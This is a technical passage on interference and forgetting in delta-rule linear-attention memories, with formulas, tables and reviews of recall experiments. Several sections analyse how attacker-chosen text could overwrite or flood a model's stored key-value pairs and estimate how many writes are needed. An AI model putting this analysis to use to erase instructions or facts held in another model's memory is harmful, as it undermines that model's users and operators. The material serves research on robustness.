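An attacker's text may produce a key that is close to the victim's but not equal to it. Suppose the memory holds only the victim's pair, so that S = vkᵀ, and write c for the dot product of the two keys. The memory returns cv for the attacker's key. At β = 1 the write error is therefore v′ − cv, and the victim's read-out becomes

v + c(v′ − cv) = (1 − c²)v + cv′.

| Dot product c | Angle between the keys | Weight of the old value | Weight of the new value |
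|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 76° | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 | 52° | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 1 |

If the two values have the same length, top-1 recall with the stored key returns the new value when c exceeds 1 − c², which happens when c is greater than about 0.618. Keys 50 degrees apart are close enough for this. The additive rule would give v + cv′, so a single write of equal strength could at best tie with the stored value, at c = 1.

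In 128 dimensions, a random key is still unlikely to fall within 50 degrees of a stored key, because the dot product of two random keys typically has a magnitude of about 0.09. But text is not random, and words of the same kind may well have much more similar keys.

Repeating the write under the same near-miss key does not help the attacker at β = 1, because the memory already returns v′ for that key and the write error is zero. With a smaller β, repeated writes approach the weights in the table but cannot pass them. An attacker who can't match the key may still succeed by writing v′ under several keys that miss in different directions. At c = 0.5, one write leaves the old value with a weight of 0.75 and the new value with 0.5. If the attacker then writes v′ under a second key that also has a dot product of 0.5 with k but is orthogonal to the first attack key, the weights become 0.5 and 1.0.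 Four such writes under mutually orthogonal keys remove the old value entirely.

Pairs with closely aligned keys can also damage each other without an attacker. Dowling and colleagues stored six pairs in memories with fixed keys and no training. The keys of pairs A and B had a dot product of 0.98, and all the others were orthogonal. They then wrote B ten more times, and then A ten times. After the B writes, the squared error at B was below 10⁻⁴ under every update rule they tried. After the A writes, the errors differed between rules, and were smallest in the memories that kept track of uncertainty. For the delta rule at β = 1, the formula shows that B keeps 4% of its own value if the memory originally stored A first, and 8% if it stored B first. In either case, A's value has a weight of 0.94 in the read-out at B.

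### Conflicting writes under noisy keys

In the table above, the query exactly matches the key under which the victim's pair was stored. A real query may differ from both the victim's key and the attacker's. Hu simulated this with 128-dimensional keys and values. In each trial, Hu started with an empty memory and drew one underlying key and two random values. Hu wrote the old value and then the new one, each under a separate noisy copy of the key rescaled to length 1, and then read the memory with the underlying key. Hu ran 1,000 trials for each noise level and used the same random draws for both rules.

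The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each of the 128 entries, so even a small σ has a large effect on the whole vector. At σ = 0.20, the noise vector is more than twice as long as the key. The middle column below gives the approximate dot product of the two noisy keys, 1/(1 + 128σ²).

| Noise level σ | Dot product of the two written keys | Mean margin for the new value, delta rule at β = 1 |
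|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.738 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.384 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.128 |

Under the additive rule, the mean margin stayed within 0.001 of zero at every noise level, because the order of the two writes makes no difference.

The interference formula explains almost all of the decline. Both written keys have about the same dot product with the query, so both values would have equal weight if the memory only added them. The delta rule subtracts a share c of the old value, where c is now the dot product of the two written keys. The ratio of the old value's weight to the new one's is then 1 − c to 1, which gives a margin of c/√(1 + (1 − c)²). This matches Hu's averages to within 0.003.

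The new value keeps a small average advantage even at c = 0.16, far below the 0.618 that an attacker needed in the previous case, because the query is in a different position. In the previous case the query equals the victim's key, so the old value starts with a weight of 1 and the attacker's with only c. In Hu's simulation the query is equally far from both keys, so subtracting even a small amount from the old value's weight leaves the new value with the larger weight. The more precisely the model's later queries reproduce the victim's key, the closer a real attack is to the previous case.

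Hu found that, at a noise level of 0.05, the advantage shrinks as the write strength β gets smaller. Replacing c with βc in the expression above gives a margin of about 0.01 at β = 0.02, compared with 0.74 at β = 1. At β = 0.02, one conflicting statement would hardly favour either value.

### The delta rule as Kaczmarz's method

For keys of length 1, the delta rule at β = 1 is an algorithm that Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. The algorithm takes the equations one at a time and moves the current estimate the shortest distance that makes each equation true. Zou, Ren and Liu (2026) apply this to a memory in *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*. Each pair imposes the equation Sk = v, and the write makes the smallest change to S that satisfies it, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the entries.

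The smallest change to S that produces a given change in the read-out at k acts only along k. Any change to S can be split into a part that acts along k and a part that acts only on directions orthogonal to k, and the orthogonal part makes the change larger without affecting the read-out at k. Even the smallest change can greatly alter the read-out of a neighbouring pair. If the neighbour's key has a dot product of 0.99 with k, its read-out moves 99% as far as the one at k.

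The connection means that results about forgetting in linear regression can be applied to these memories. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study a linear model that learns a sequence of tasks, fitting each one perfectly before moving to the next, without revisiting earlier ones. They show that if each task has a single example, the procedure is Kaczmarz's method. Each row of S is such a model, with the key as its input and one entry of the value as its target.

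They assume that one linear map fits all the tasks. For a memory, this means that some matrix returns the right value for every key, so no two pairs contradict each other. They define forgetting as the average squared error over all the tasks seen so far, measured after the last one. With their scaling of inputs and targets, forgetting can't exceed 1.

### When the two values fit one linear map

Evron and colleagues prove that, for two pairs with a single key each, the second write leaves the first pair intact for every choice of compatible values only if the keys are orthogonal or parallel. When the angle θ between the keys lies between these two cases, the error at the first key can be as large as cos θ sin θ.

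In the interference formula, the damage at k is the product of the write error and the dot product of the keys, which is cos θ. To bound the write error, suppose the memory has stored the first pair, and let the row vector w be the map that fits both pairs. The part of k′ along k already produces the right output, because the memory matches w in that direction. Only the part of k′ orthogonal to k can produce an error, and that part has length sin θ. If w has length at most 1, the write error is at most sin θ, and the damage at k is at most cos θ sin θ.

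This product is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals ½. Little of the error carries over between almost orthogonal keys. If the keys are almost parallel, the error itself is small, because similar keys must have similar values if one modest linear map fits both. At 10 degrees the damage is at most 0.17.

An attacker can choose a value that does not follow the shared map. If the memory holds only the victim's pair, and the attacker's and victim's values are orthogonal and have length 1, the change at k is c(v′ − cv). Its length is c√(1 + c²), which grows as the keys become more similar. It is 0.87 at 45 degrees, 1.38 at 10 degrees, and 1.41 for identical keys, which is the full distance between the two values. Identical keys are therefore the worst case for a deliberate contradiction, whereas compatible facts cause the largest change at intermediate similarity.

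The two situations also differ if the text alternates between the pairs. Evron and colleagues show that forgetting dies away when the values are compatible, although the angle that causes the most forgetting becomes smaller. After ten rounds, that angle is about 13 degrees and the forgetting is at most 0.009. If the keys are identical and the values contradict each other, the memory never settles on one value, and at β = 1 it returns whichever was written last.

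### Sequences that cause almost total forgetting

A memory that reads its text once can lose stored values even when they are compatible. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of tasks in which forgetting comes arbitrarily close to 1, even though a single linear map fits every task. The keys are two-dimensional, one per task, and rotate slowly through 90 degrees over the sequence.

A small version shows the mechanism. Each key has two entries, and its correct value is the second entry. The memory first stores the key (1, 0) with the value 0. It then writes 30 more keys, each with its correct value and each turned 3 degrees from the one before, ending at (0, 1). Consecutive keys are so close that the error at each write is only about 0.05. But every write pushes the read-out for the first key in the same direction, and after the last one the memory returns 0.96 for (1, 0) instead of 0.

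Larger steps do less damage here. A single jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would leave the first pair unchanged because the two keys are orthogonal. The slow rotation is harmful because every key overlaps strongly with its neighbours, so errors pass almost undiminished from one key to the next.

Evron and colleagues crowd most of the keys near the start of the rotation so that the average error over all pairs is high, not just the error on the first. For forgetting above 0.9, their proof uses 7,201 pairs. The first 7,081 keys lie within about 7 degrees of each other, and the remaining 120 cover the rest of the quarter turn. Their proof needs this many pairs, but a shorter sequence could also work.

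The construction is more useful as evidence about the cause of forgetting than as an attack. Steering a trained model's keys along such a path would be hard, and an attacker could instead contradict the stored value directly with one write under the victim's key at β = 1. At every step, there is a two-column matrix that returns all 7,201 values exactly, so the memory loses pairs because of the order in which they arrive, not because it lacks capacity.

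### Overwriting a memory with room to spare

The interference formula applies from the second write onwards, although *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* links overwriting to a memory that is already full. If a memory with keys of length 128 holds a single pair, one write under the same key at β = 1 erases that pair.

The capacity theorems do not limit this attack. They concern whether some matrix can return the right value for every pair in a set. A targeted overwrite replaces one value with another under the same key, so the memory holds no more pairs than before and returns the latest value exactly. A larger matrix does not help against a write that uses the victim's key. Longer keys reduce accidental overlap, but a dot product of 1 gives the same result at any length. The attacker's main obstacle is still finding text that produces a key close enough to the victim's.

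## Calculations of how many writes wear down old pairs

An attacker who cannot find text that reproduces the victim's key can instead wear down the stored pair with many writes under other keys. The number of writes needed depends on those keys. In a delta-rule memory with d_k = 128 and β = 1, 128 writes under mutually orthogonal keys erase all old values, while 128 writes under random keys leave on average 37% of each old value.

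### Erasing the whole matrix

Multiplying out the delta rule gives the new state as

S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is what the write keeps of the old state, and the second is what it adds. At β = 1 the factor I − kkᵀ is a projection, which deletes the component of each row of S along k and keeps the rest. After m writes the old state has passed through m such projections in turn. Evron and colleagues base their analysis of forgetting on the same chain of projections.

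For orthonormal keys (mutually orthogonal and of length 1), the product of the projections is I − k₁k₁ᵀ − … − kₘkₘᵀ. With d_k such keys, the outer products add up to I, so the product is zero. The memory then holds only the attacker's pairs, no matter how many pairs it held before or how often the text repeated them.

The attack keys don't have to match any stored key. The memory [3 2; 1 5] from the first example stores its two pairs under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Writing the value (0, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the memory to [0.96 −0.72; −1.76 1.32], and then writing (0, 0) under (0.8, −0.6) changes it to a matrix of zeros.

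The attack keys have to be orthogonal to each other. If they were 45 degrees apart in this two-dimensional memory, up to 71% of an old read-out could survive both writes. At a smaller write strength β, a full pass through d_k orthonormal keys multiplies the old state by 1 − β. At β = 0.5, an attacker would need five passes, or 640 writes at d_k = 128, to reduce the old state to 3%.

### What a short flood cannot reach

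Each write adds a matrix ukᵀ, for some vector u, so it changes the read-out only for queries with a component along the key k. The keys of m writes span at most m dimensions, so if m < d_k, all queries in a subspace of at least d_k − m dimensions return exactly what they did before. For example, after 100 writes at d_k = 128, at least 28 dimensions are unaffected. This holds for any keys, values and β, and it is the only guarantee against flooding that d_k alone provides.

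A stored pair is completely safe only if its key is orthogonal to every attack key. If the memory holds one pair under a random key, m writes with orthonormal keys at β = 1 remove on average m/d_k of the pair's value. With d_k = 128, 64 writes remove half of it on average.

A decay gate removes the guarantee, because it also shrinks the state in directions orthogonal to the new key. If every token multiplies the state by α = 0.98, then after 127 writes the read-out falls to 8% of its original value even in the one dimension that the keys may have missed. An attacker may not need keys that cover many directions, because text that makes the gate decay the state faster also erases old pairs. Attacks on the recurrent model Mamba exploit its gates in this way.

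### How fast random writes wear down a value

Most text will not produce a neat set of orthogonal keys. A simple alternative is to treat the keys of the flood as independent random vectors of length 1, spread evenly over all directions. The average of kkᵀ is then I/d_k, so one write multiplies the old contents on average by 1 − β/d_k. Because the keys are independent, the average surviving share after m writes is

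(1 − β/d_k)ᵐ.

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* derives a more general retention formula of this kind for DeltaNet, which also covers keys that favour some directions. The share of an old value that remains does not depend on what else the memory holds. At d_k = 128, half of the old value is left after about 88 writes when β = 1, and after about 4,400 writes when β = 0.02. Random keys erase old values more slowly than orthonormal ones because each new key partly repeats directions that earlier writes have already cleared.

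The new pairs also add noise to the old read-out. Suppose their values have length 1 and point in random directions, independently of the keys, and let E be the expected sum of the squared entries of S. Since kᵀk = 1,

(I − βkkᵀ)² = I − β(2 − β)kkᵀ.

A write therefore removes on average a fraction β(2 − β)/d_k of E, and its own contribution adds β². The two balance when E = d_kβ/(2 − β). A query of length 1 picks up on average 1/d_k of this, so the squared length of the noise settles at

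β/(2 − β).

The Kronecker paper's steady-state equation for DeltaNet gives the same result under these assumptions. The noise vector is as long as a value vector at β = 1 and a tenth as long at β = 0.02.

Further writes do not raise this noise level. A memory that has already processed a long text with similar keys and write strengths is about as noisy before these writes as after them. The old pair disappears because its share of the read-out keeps shrinking.

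### A rough lifetime for top-1 recall

Neither formula gives the point at which top-1 recall fails. The estimate below is not a published result. It combines the two formulas with the earlier argument that the right value's score has to exceed the largest of many random wrong scores, and it assumes the following:

- All writes have the same β and keys of length 1, and there is no decay gate.
- The keys are independent and spread evenly over all directions.
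- The values and the n candidates have length 1 and independent random directions.
- The noise had already reached its steady level when the memory wrote the victim's pair.
- The text states the victim's pair once, and the later query equals its key exactly.

A single write stores the value v at strength β. After m more writes, the right value's score is therefore about βe^(−βm/d_k). The noise spreads over d_v dimensions, so the score of a wrong candidate has a standard deviation of √(β/((2 − β)d_v)), and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times as large. The right value stops winning when

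βe^(−βm/d_k) = √(2β ln n/((2 − β)d_v)).

Squaring both sides and solving for m gives the lifetime

m ≈ (d_k/2β) ln[β(2 − β)d_v/(2 ln n)].

For d_k = d_v = 128 and 1,000 candidates, the results are:

| Write strength β | Length of the noise | Lifetime in writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | about 140 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | about 250 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | about 330 |
| 0.15 | 0.28 | about 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | about 360 |
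| 0.06 | 0.18 | about 80 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | none |

Each token is one write, so 140 writes cover about 100 words of English. The longest lifetime, at a β of about 0.15, is only about a page of text.

These figures describe a typical pair. If scores are Gaussian, about two-thirds of old pairs would still pass at the listed age. If 98% must pass, the lifetime at β = 1 drops to about 90 writes, and the longest achievable lifetime is about 180 writes, near β = 0.3.

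### Why a small write strength is not a full defence

Lowering β slows the wear on old pairs, but it also stores each new pair more weakly. The stored signal shrinks in proportion to β, while the noise shrinks more slowly, roughly as the square root of β. For the sizes in the table, when β is below about 0.056, a pair that appears once in the text is typically lost in the noise as soon as the memory writes it. The Kronecker paper describes the same tradeoff between keeping old memory and acquiring new memory.

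The small step sizes that Hu measured in trained TTT layers would all fall below this limit. Hu cautions that these layers normalise the read-out before computing the error, so the step size alone does not determine how they update. The comparison suggests only that a plain delta-rule memory with such small steps would depend on repeated writes.

A model can avoid much of this trade-off by varying β from token to token. When write strengths differ, the surviving share is approximately exp(−Σβᵢ/d_k). If a model writes an important pair at β = 1 and everything after it at β = 0.1, the same calculation gives a lifetime of about 3,300 writes. But an attacker who finds text that makes the model write at β = 1 cuts the lifetime back to about 140 writes.

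### Memories that lose everything and memories that keep recent items

In an additive memory, by contrast, old pairs do not fade. Each write adds noise that affects all pairs alike, so a recent pair is no easier to recall than an old one. With d = 128 and 1,000 candidates, a typical pair remains recallable until the memory holds about 1,190 pairs. An attacker writing random pairs therefore needs more writes to make old pairs unrecallable in an additive memory that starts empty than in a delta-rule memory. Once that happens, however, the noise also impairs recall of new pairs, including the attacker's own.

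Physicists studied this contrast in the 1980s in the Hopfield network, a memory of N two-state neurons. It stores patterns with an additive rule and recalls one by feeding its output back in until the activity settles. Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, recounts that beyond about 0.138N patterns the network loses all of them at once. The usual name for this is the "blackout catastrophe" (*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, 2024). The loss is abrupt because the feedback amplifies errors. A matrix that the model reads only once degrades more gradually.

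Giorgio Parisi's 1986 remedy was to limit each connection to values between −A and A. New patterns then push out old ones, and in his simulations the network kept about the last 0.04N patterns. Lepre's analysis shows that the noise in this network is the same for patterns of every age and that old patterns are lost because their signal fades, as in the delta-rule calculation above. Choosing A involves a trade-off similar to the one for β, because a larger bound makes the signal fade more slowly but adds noise. Memories last longest at an intermediate value of about 0.35.

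Nadal and colleagues proposed another scheme in the same year, in which the network learns each new pattern more strongly than the last. Brunel and Nadal (1997), in *Modeling Memory*, compare such networks to human short-term memory, in which new items also displace old ones. Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, rescaled the scheme so that new patterns have constant strength and old ones decay exponentially, then calculated its capacity. When recall has to be very accurate, the highest capacity they calculated is 1/e, or about 37%, of the Hopfield network's. Under a looser criterion, simulations with up to N = 320 neurons gave a capacity of about 0.059N patterns, compared with 0.138N for the Hopfield network.

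The same factor appears in the delta-rule estimate. For large d_v the best write strength is small, so 2 − β is close to 2 and the lifetime becomes (d_k/2β) ln(βd_v/ln n). This is largest at β = e ln n/d_v, where it equals

d_k d_v/(2e ln n).

For equal key and value lengths and the same number of candidates, this capacity is lower than the optimal top-1 capacity by a factor of e. A memory that must keep accepting new pairs therefore loses almost two-thirds of the optimal capacity.

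Models in which old items fade commonly have a lower capacity than those that do not forget. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) reports a capacity of about 0.18 for its own network, compared with about 0.9 for a related one that does not forget. Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025) find in *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* that very fast decay leaves only a few retrievable memories, while very slow decay brings back the blackout.

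*Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) describes an attempt around 1990 to build an associative memory on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing.

### Repeated facts, heads and layers

Repetition helps most when β is small. Stating a fact r times in a row under the same key stores it at strength 1 − (1 − β)ʳ instead of β. At β = 0.02, two statements lift a typical pair above the noise for about 1,200 further writes, and ten statements keep it there for about 11,000. At β = 1, repeating a fact immediately adds no strength, but restating it later restores the strength it has lost to other writes.

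Mézard and colleagues found that a network never forgets a pattern it relearns often enough, even at settings where it cannot retain a pattern learned only once. The delta-rule estimate gives the same result. At β = 0.02, a fact repeated at least once every 2,950 writes or so can be recalled indefinitely, although a fact stated only once would be lost immediately. At β = 0.15, the longest safe gap between repetitions is about 765 writes, nearly twice the lifetime of a fact stated once. Repeating an important instruction after a long stretch of untrusted text is therefore an easy precaution, if the repetition produces nearly the same key.

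Extra heads and layers do not make a flood take longer to reach each state, because every token writes to all of them at once. In the Kronecker paper's tests, the models with 1.5 billion parameters have 24 layers with 16 heads each, so one token makes 384 writes. The states can help each other if several of them store the same fact. Suppose H heads hold it with independent noise and the model adds up their evidence. The signal then grows by a factor of H and the noise by √H, which extends the lifetime by

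(d_k/2β) ln H.

At β = 1, 16 such heads would raise the lifetime from about 140 to 320 writes, and all 384 states would raise it to about 520. This calculation is optimistic because trained heads probably specialise, and a given fact may be in only a few of them. The benefit would be greater at smaller β. With 16 heads at β = 0.15, the lifetime would be about 1,600 writes.

### When the keys are not random

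The assumption that keys are evenly spread is the most likely to fail. In the architecture tested in the Kronecker paper, the model applies the SiLU activation function to the keys, then scales them to length 1. SiLU never returns less than about −0.28 but has no upper limit, so large entries are always positive and the keys of different tokens are likely to share a common direction.

Pairs fade faster in directions where the keys are concentrated. If all keys spread evenly over only 32 of the 128 dimensions, the half-life at β = 1 falls from 88 writes to about 22. Writes would not change the other 96 dimensions, but those dimensions would hold no pairs from the text.

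A shared direction is more useful to an attacker who writes the same value every time. Suppose each key has a component of about 0.32 along one common direction and is otherwise random, so that any two keys have an average dot product of 0.1. If the memory holds only the victim's pair, then after m writes at β = 1 the attacker's value has an average weight of 1 − 0.9ᵐ in the victim's read-out. The attacker's value outweighs the old one after about 17 writes, although none of the attack keys is close to the victim's. With evenly spread keys, the attacker's contributions would average to zero. The lifetime of 140 writes is therefore an estimate for unrelated text, and an attacker who chooses the text could need far fewer.

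## Controlled recall tests with longer lists and more similar keys

The estimates so far treat keys as random or hand-picked vectors, but a trained model's keys may be better separated or more crowded. Experiments can check this by storing a list of known key-value pairs in a memory and retrieving the values, then repeating the test with longer lists or more similar keys.

### From short lists to streams with many queries

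*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) tested capacity and overwriting separately. The capacity test used small models trained with the additive rule on lists of distinct keys. With keys of length 64, errors began at about 60 pairs, close to the exact-recall limit of 64. The overwriting test made 40 writes to 20 keys, so the correct answer was the latest value written under a key. The delta rule did best on this test. Because the tests were separate, they don't show how well the delta rule replaces values when the memory is nearly full.

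A common later test is multi-query associative recall, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each stream contains many pairs of a key token followed by a value token, then repeats the keys, and the model has to give the matching value for each. Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DeltaNet-PC*, trained a DeltaNet of width 256 on streams of 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 8,192. Each pair takes two tokens and the queries also take up space, so a stream has room for fewer than 256 pairs. The model's states held about 65,000 numbers in total. After 1,024 training streams, it answered every test query correctly, in a single run. This shows that DeltaNet can handle a list of this size, but not at what length it starts to fail.

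Morrill and Zemel filled the memory completely in another task, in which a model of width 256 had to store a sequence of 256 tokens and then reproduce it. The key for each token combined the previous token with its position. During recall the model built each key from its own last answer, so one error could spoil the next lookup. Guessing would have scored 10%, and no write rule solved the task with untrained projections. Training gave these results:

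| Write rule | Tokens recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| Additive | 66% |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 26% |
| Least squares over all pairs so far | 100% |

The delta rule's low score fits the earlier calculation of how later writes erode stored values. Recall starts with the oldest pair, and 255 later writes under random keys would leave only 37% of its value, whereas values in an additive memory do not fade. DeltaNet would probably do better than this version because it computes β for each token. The least-squares memory keeps a second matrix that summarises all earlier keys, which lets it add a new pair while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. Orthogonal keys would have given all three rules a perfect score, so training evidently did not produce them for the additive and delta rules.

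### One needle or several

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model reads a long text containing a short statement, such as a code word with a number, and must give the number at the end. Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Integral DeltaNet* on models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. They used 500 examples for each task and text length. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave their delta-rule models of this size 16 heads per layer with a 128 × 128 state each, or 262,144 numbers per layer. The models in the *Integral DeltaNet* tests probably had similar states.

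The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the hidden text contains one number or several, each under its own key.

| Model | One, 1K tokens | One, 4K tokens | Several, 1K tokens | Several, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 100.0 | 80.6 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 88.8 | 89.8 | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 100.0 | 70.0 | 47.2 | 20.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 99.6 | 74.2 | 45.2 | 23.8 |
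| Mamba-2 (decay only) | 100.0 | 65.8 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 86.2 | 98.4 | 77.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the extra needles cut the accuracy of the delta-rule models to roughly half. The length of the text can't explain the drop, because a model makes the same number of writes for a given length whether the text contains one needle or several. The transformer answers 98.4% correctly, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain it either.

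One explanation is that similarly worded statements produce similar keys, so their values blend or replace each other. Another is that the one-needle test hardly requires a key, because a model can answer by storing the only number that stands out. At 4,000 tokens the recurrent models score between 18% and 30%. If the text contained four needles, for example, picking one at random would score 25%. The models may still retain the numbers but not which key each one belongs to.

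The one-needle scores are much better than the earlier estimate of a few hundred writes for unrelated text at constant β would suggest, probably because trained models write the needle strongly and the filler weakly. Assuming this pattern raised the estimate to about 3,300 writes.

Recall also depends on the filler text. At 8,000 tokens, twice the training length, DeltaNet found every needle in repetitive text but only 47.6% in natural text. Repeated sentences should produce nearly the same keys, so they overwrite the state along fewer directions. In the repetitive text, Gated DeltaNet found only 63.6% of needles and Mamba-2 found 21.4%. Both have decay gates, which shrink old pairs regardless of the filler.

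A larger state did not reliably help. Oh and colleagues also trained models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over six tasks that require finding information in real documents. Kimi Delta Attention scored 21.1%. Doubling its key length did not change this average, although it doubles the limit for exact recall. Doubling the value length raised the average to 22.2%. The models with larger states had narrower layers elsewhere to keep the number of parameters equal, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Even so, a trained model may not store as many pairs as its matrix can provably hold.

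### Three writes that no single matrix can keep

Oh and colleagues use a worked example to show why the choice of rule cannot resolve every conflict. Three keys of length 1 lie in a plane, with the first halfway between the other two and 60 degrees from each, so k₁ = k₂ + k₃. The memory stores "No" under k₁, then "Yes" under k₂ and k₃. The vectors for the two answers are orthogonal, and the one for "No" is √2 times as long. The answer to a query is whichever vector has the larger dot product with the read-out.

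| Update | "No" under k₁ | "Yes" under k₂ | "Yes" under k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | kept | lost | lost |
| Additive rule with decay before the second write | lost | kept | kept |
| Delta rule, β = ¼ then 1 and 1 | lost | kept | kept |
| Delta rule, β = 1 throughout | lost | lost | kept |

The first three rows come from the paper's proof, and the last comes from working through the same update with β = 1. The additive memory returns half the sum of both answers under k₂ and k₃, and "No" is selected only because its vector is longer. The delta rule in the last row stores the third pair perfectly but moves the read-out under k₂ back towards "No".

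No choice of decay or write strength lets the memory recall all three pairs correctly. Since k₁ = k₂ + k₃, the read-out under k₁ is always the sum of the other two read-outs. If both of those favour "Yes", so does their sum. This is the rank limit in two dimensions. The rule and the order and strengths of the writes determine which pair the memory fails to recall.

### Facts stored under text embeddings

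In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) measure how recall changes with key similarity. They make both keys and values with a fixed sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a 384-dimensional vector and gives related texts similar vectors. They store facts in an additive memory that decays by 1% per write, and take the stored value closest to the read-out as the answer.

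All questions in the paper's main test use the same template to ask for an attribute of an entity. The keys have a mean cosine similarity of about 0.7. The last column shows the number of facts, calculated from the reported percentages, which are averages over five trials.

| Facts stored | Accuracy | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 20 | 5% | 1 |
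| 50 | 4% | 2 |
| 75 | 1.3% | 1 |

The memory gets only one or two facts right, however many it holds. This is also true with other data. On 10,000 laboratory measurements of wine, whose keys have a mean similarity of 0.96 within each type of measurement, accuracy is 0.02%, or two correct answers. On 2,000 images, it is 0.05%, or one correct answer. The memory is probably returning nearly the same value for every question.

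Zahn and colleagues also varied the wording to make the keys less alike. With a mean similarity of 0.34, accuracy fell to 50% at about 20 facts, compared with five or fewer when similarity was above 0.6. Their abstract gives a range of 20 to 75 facts for moderate similarity.

The test measures overlap between values as well as between keys, so similar keys alone do not explain the failure at five facts. When the query equals a stored key, the right value has a weight of 1 and each of the others about 0.66. Decay lowers the right value's weight to no less than 0.96 after four more writes, so it would still score highest by a clear margin if the values were orthogonal. But the values, like the keys, are text embeddings. If one value resembles many of the others, their weights all raise its score, and it can score highest for every question.

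The test of corrections by Zahn and colleagues provides even less evidence about overwriting. They stored 100 facts, wrote new values for ten of them and then tested recall of all 100. The memory recalled none of the new values and one of the other 90 facts (1.1%). Zahn and colleagues attribute the losses to the updates, but they give no score from before the updates, and in the main test the memory could already recall only one of 75 facts. The memory was also additive, so the results don't show how the delta rule overwrites.

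### Whether capacity or training can help

Zahn and colleagues conclude that no increase in model capacity or training data can overcome interference when keys overlap in meaning, which is too strong even for fixed keys. Suppose 75 384-dimensional keys of length 1 all have a dot product of 0.7 with one another. They are linearly independent, so some matrix returns every value exactly. If the values are orthogonal and have length 1, the least-squares solution magnifies query errors by a factor of at most 1/√0.3 ≈ 1.8. At a similarity of 0.96, the maximum is 5, which is still usable if queries are precise. Real embeddings overlap unevenly, and near-duplicates would make the matrix much more sensitive to query errors.

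The delta rule does not find this matrix in a single pass, but it does not always fail either. Assume that all keys have the same dot product c with one another, the values are orthogonal and β = 1. After m further writes, the old value's weight in its own read-out is

1 − c(1 − (1 − c)ᵐ),

which falls towards 1 − c. The most recent value has weight c there, and the others have less. At c = 0.34 the old value never falls below 0.66 while the keys remain linearly independent, so it continues to win. At c = 0.7 a single write is enough to reverse the order, with 0.51 for the old value and 0.7 for the new one. For long lists the dividing line is c = 0.5. This calculation supports part of the warning, since a delta-rule memory at full strength would also confuse facts whose keys are as similar as 0.7.

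Trained models need not use such keys. Zahn and colleagues test a stand-in for Titans that, unlike Titans, neither learns its key projections nor corrects errors when it writes. Morrill and Zemel trained a model with learned key projections, using images of handwritten characters as keys and images of digits as values, then tested it on characters it had not seen in training. With a least-squares memory of width 256, the model recalled 99.99% of the values for lists of 128 pairs. The inputs were correlated, but the model learned projections that separated them well enough for accurate recall. The result does not show that a delta-rule layer trained on ordinary text would learn equally good projections.

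Zahn and colleagues' own comparison also contradicts the claim that design makes no difference. They tested a modern Hopfield network, which retrieves with a softmax as a transformer does, on facts from Wikipedia. With 100 facts, it recalled 1% at a softmax sharpness of 1 and 97% at a sharpness of 8. At 8, recall fell to 43% with 500 facts and 10.5% with 1,000, but they didn't test higher settings. If the query matches its key exactly and all other keys have a similarity of 0.1, a sharpness of 8 gives the right fact e^7.2, or about 1,300, times the weight of any other, so about 1,300 other facts would together match its weight. Doubling the sharpness would raise that number to nearly two million.

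They measured a mean similarity of 0.1 across their 16,309 Wikipedia facts, far below the 0.3 to 0.7 that they call typical of real knowledge. But a varied collection can have a low mean and still contain clusters of near-identical records. The risk of accidental collisions is probably highest in lists such as patient records or product specifications, where the same sentence recurs with a different name and number.

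### What the states of trained models reveal about their keys

Keys that cluster in a few directions should be detectable from the state, because each write changes the state only along its key. In *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, Nazari and Rusch (2026) look for this clustering in DeltaNet and related models. They compute the state's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The singular values measure how strongly the state stretches each of its main directions, so a state that stretches all 128 directions equally has a stable rank of 128.

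One study found that a few directions dominate the state of a trained DeltaNet with 370 million parameters. It also proved a lower bound on the state's stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate. The bound depends on the keys and values, and is higher when the keys cover their directions more evenly. A low stable rank can therefore be a sign of crowded keys, but similar values can also cause it.

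Recall uses more of the memory's directions than ordinary prediction, which needs few of them. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the entries of every key and query in a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and then fine-tuned it briefly. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly, from 16.8 to 16.3, but its accuracy in finding needles in texts of about 4,000 tokens fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. When they halved the keys in the linear layers of Qwen3.5 9B, which also has ordinary attention layers, needle accuracy stayed at 100%.

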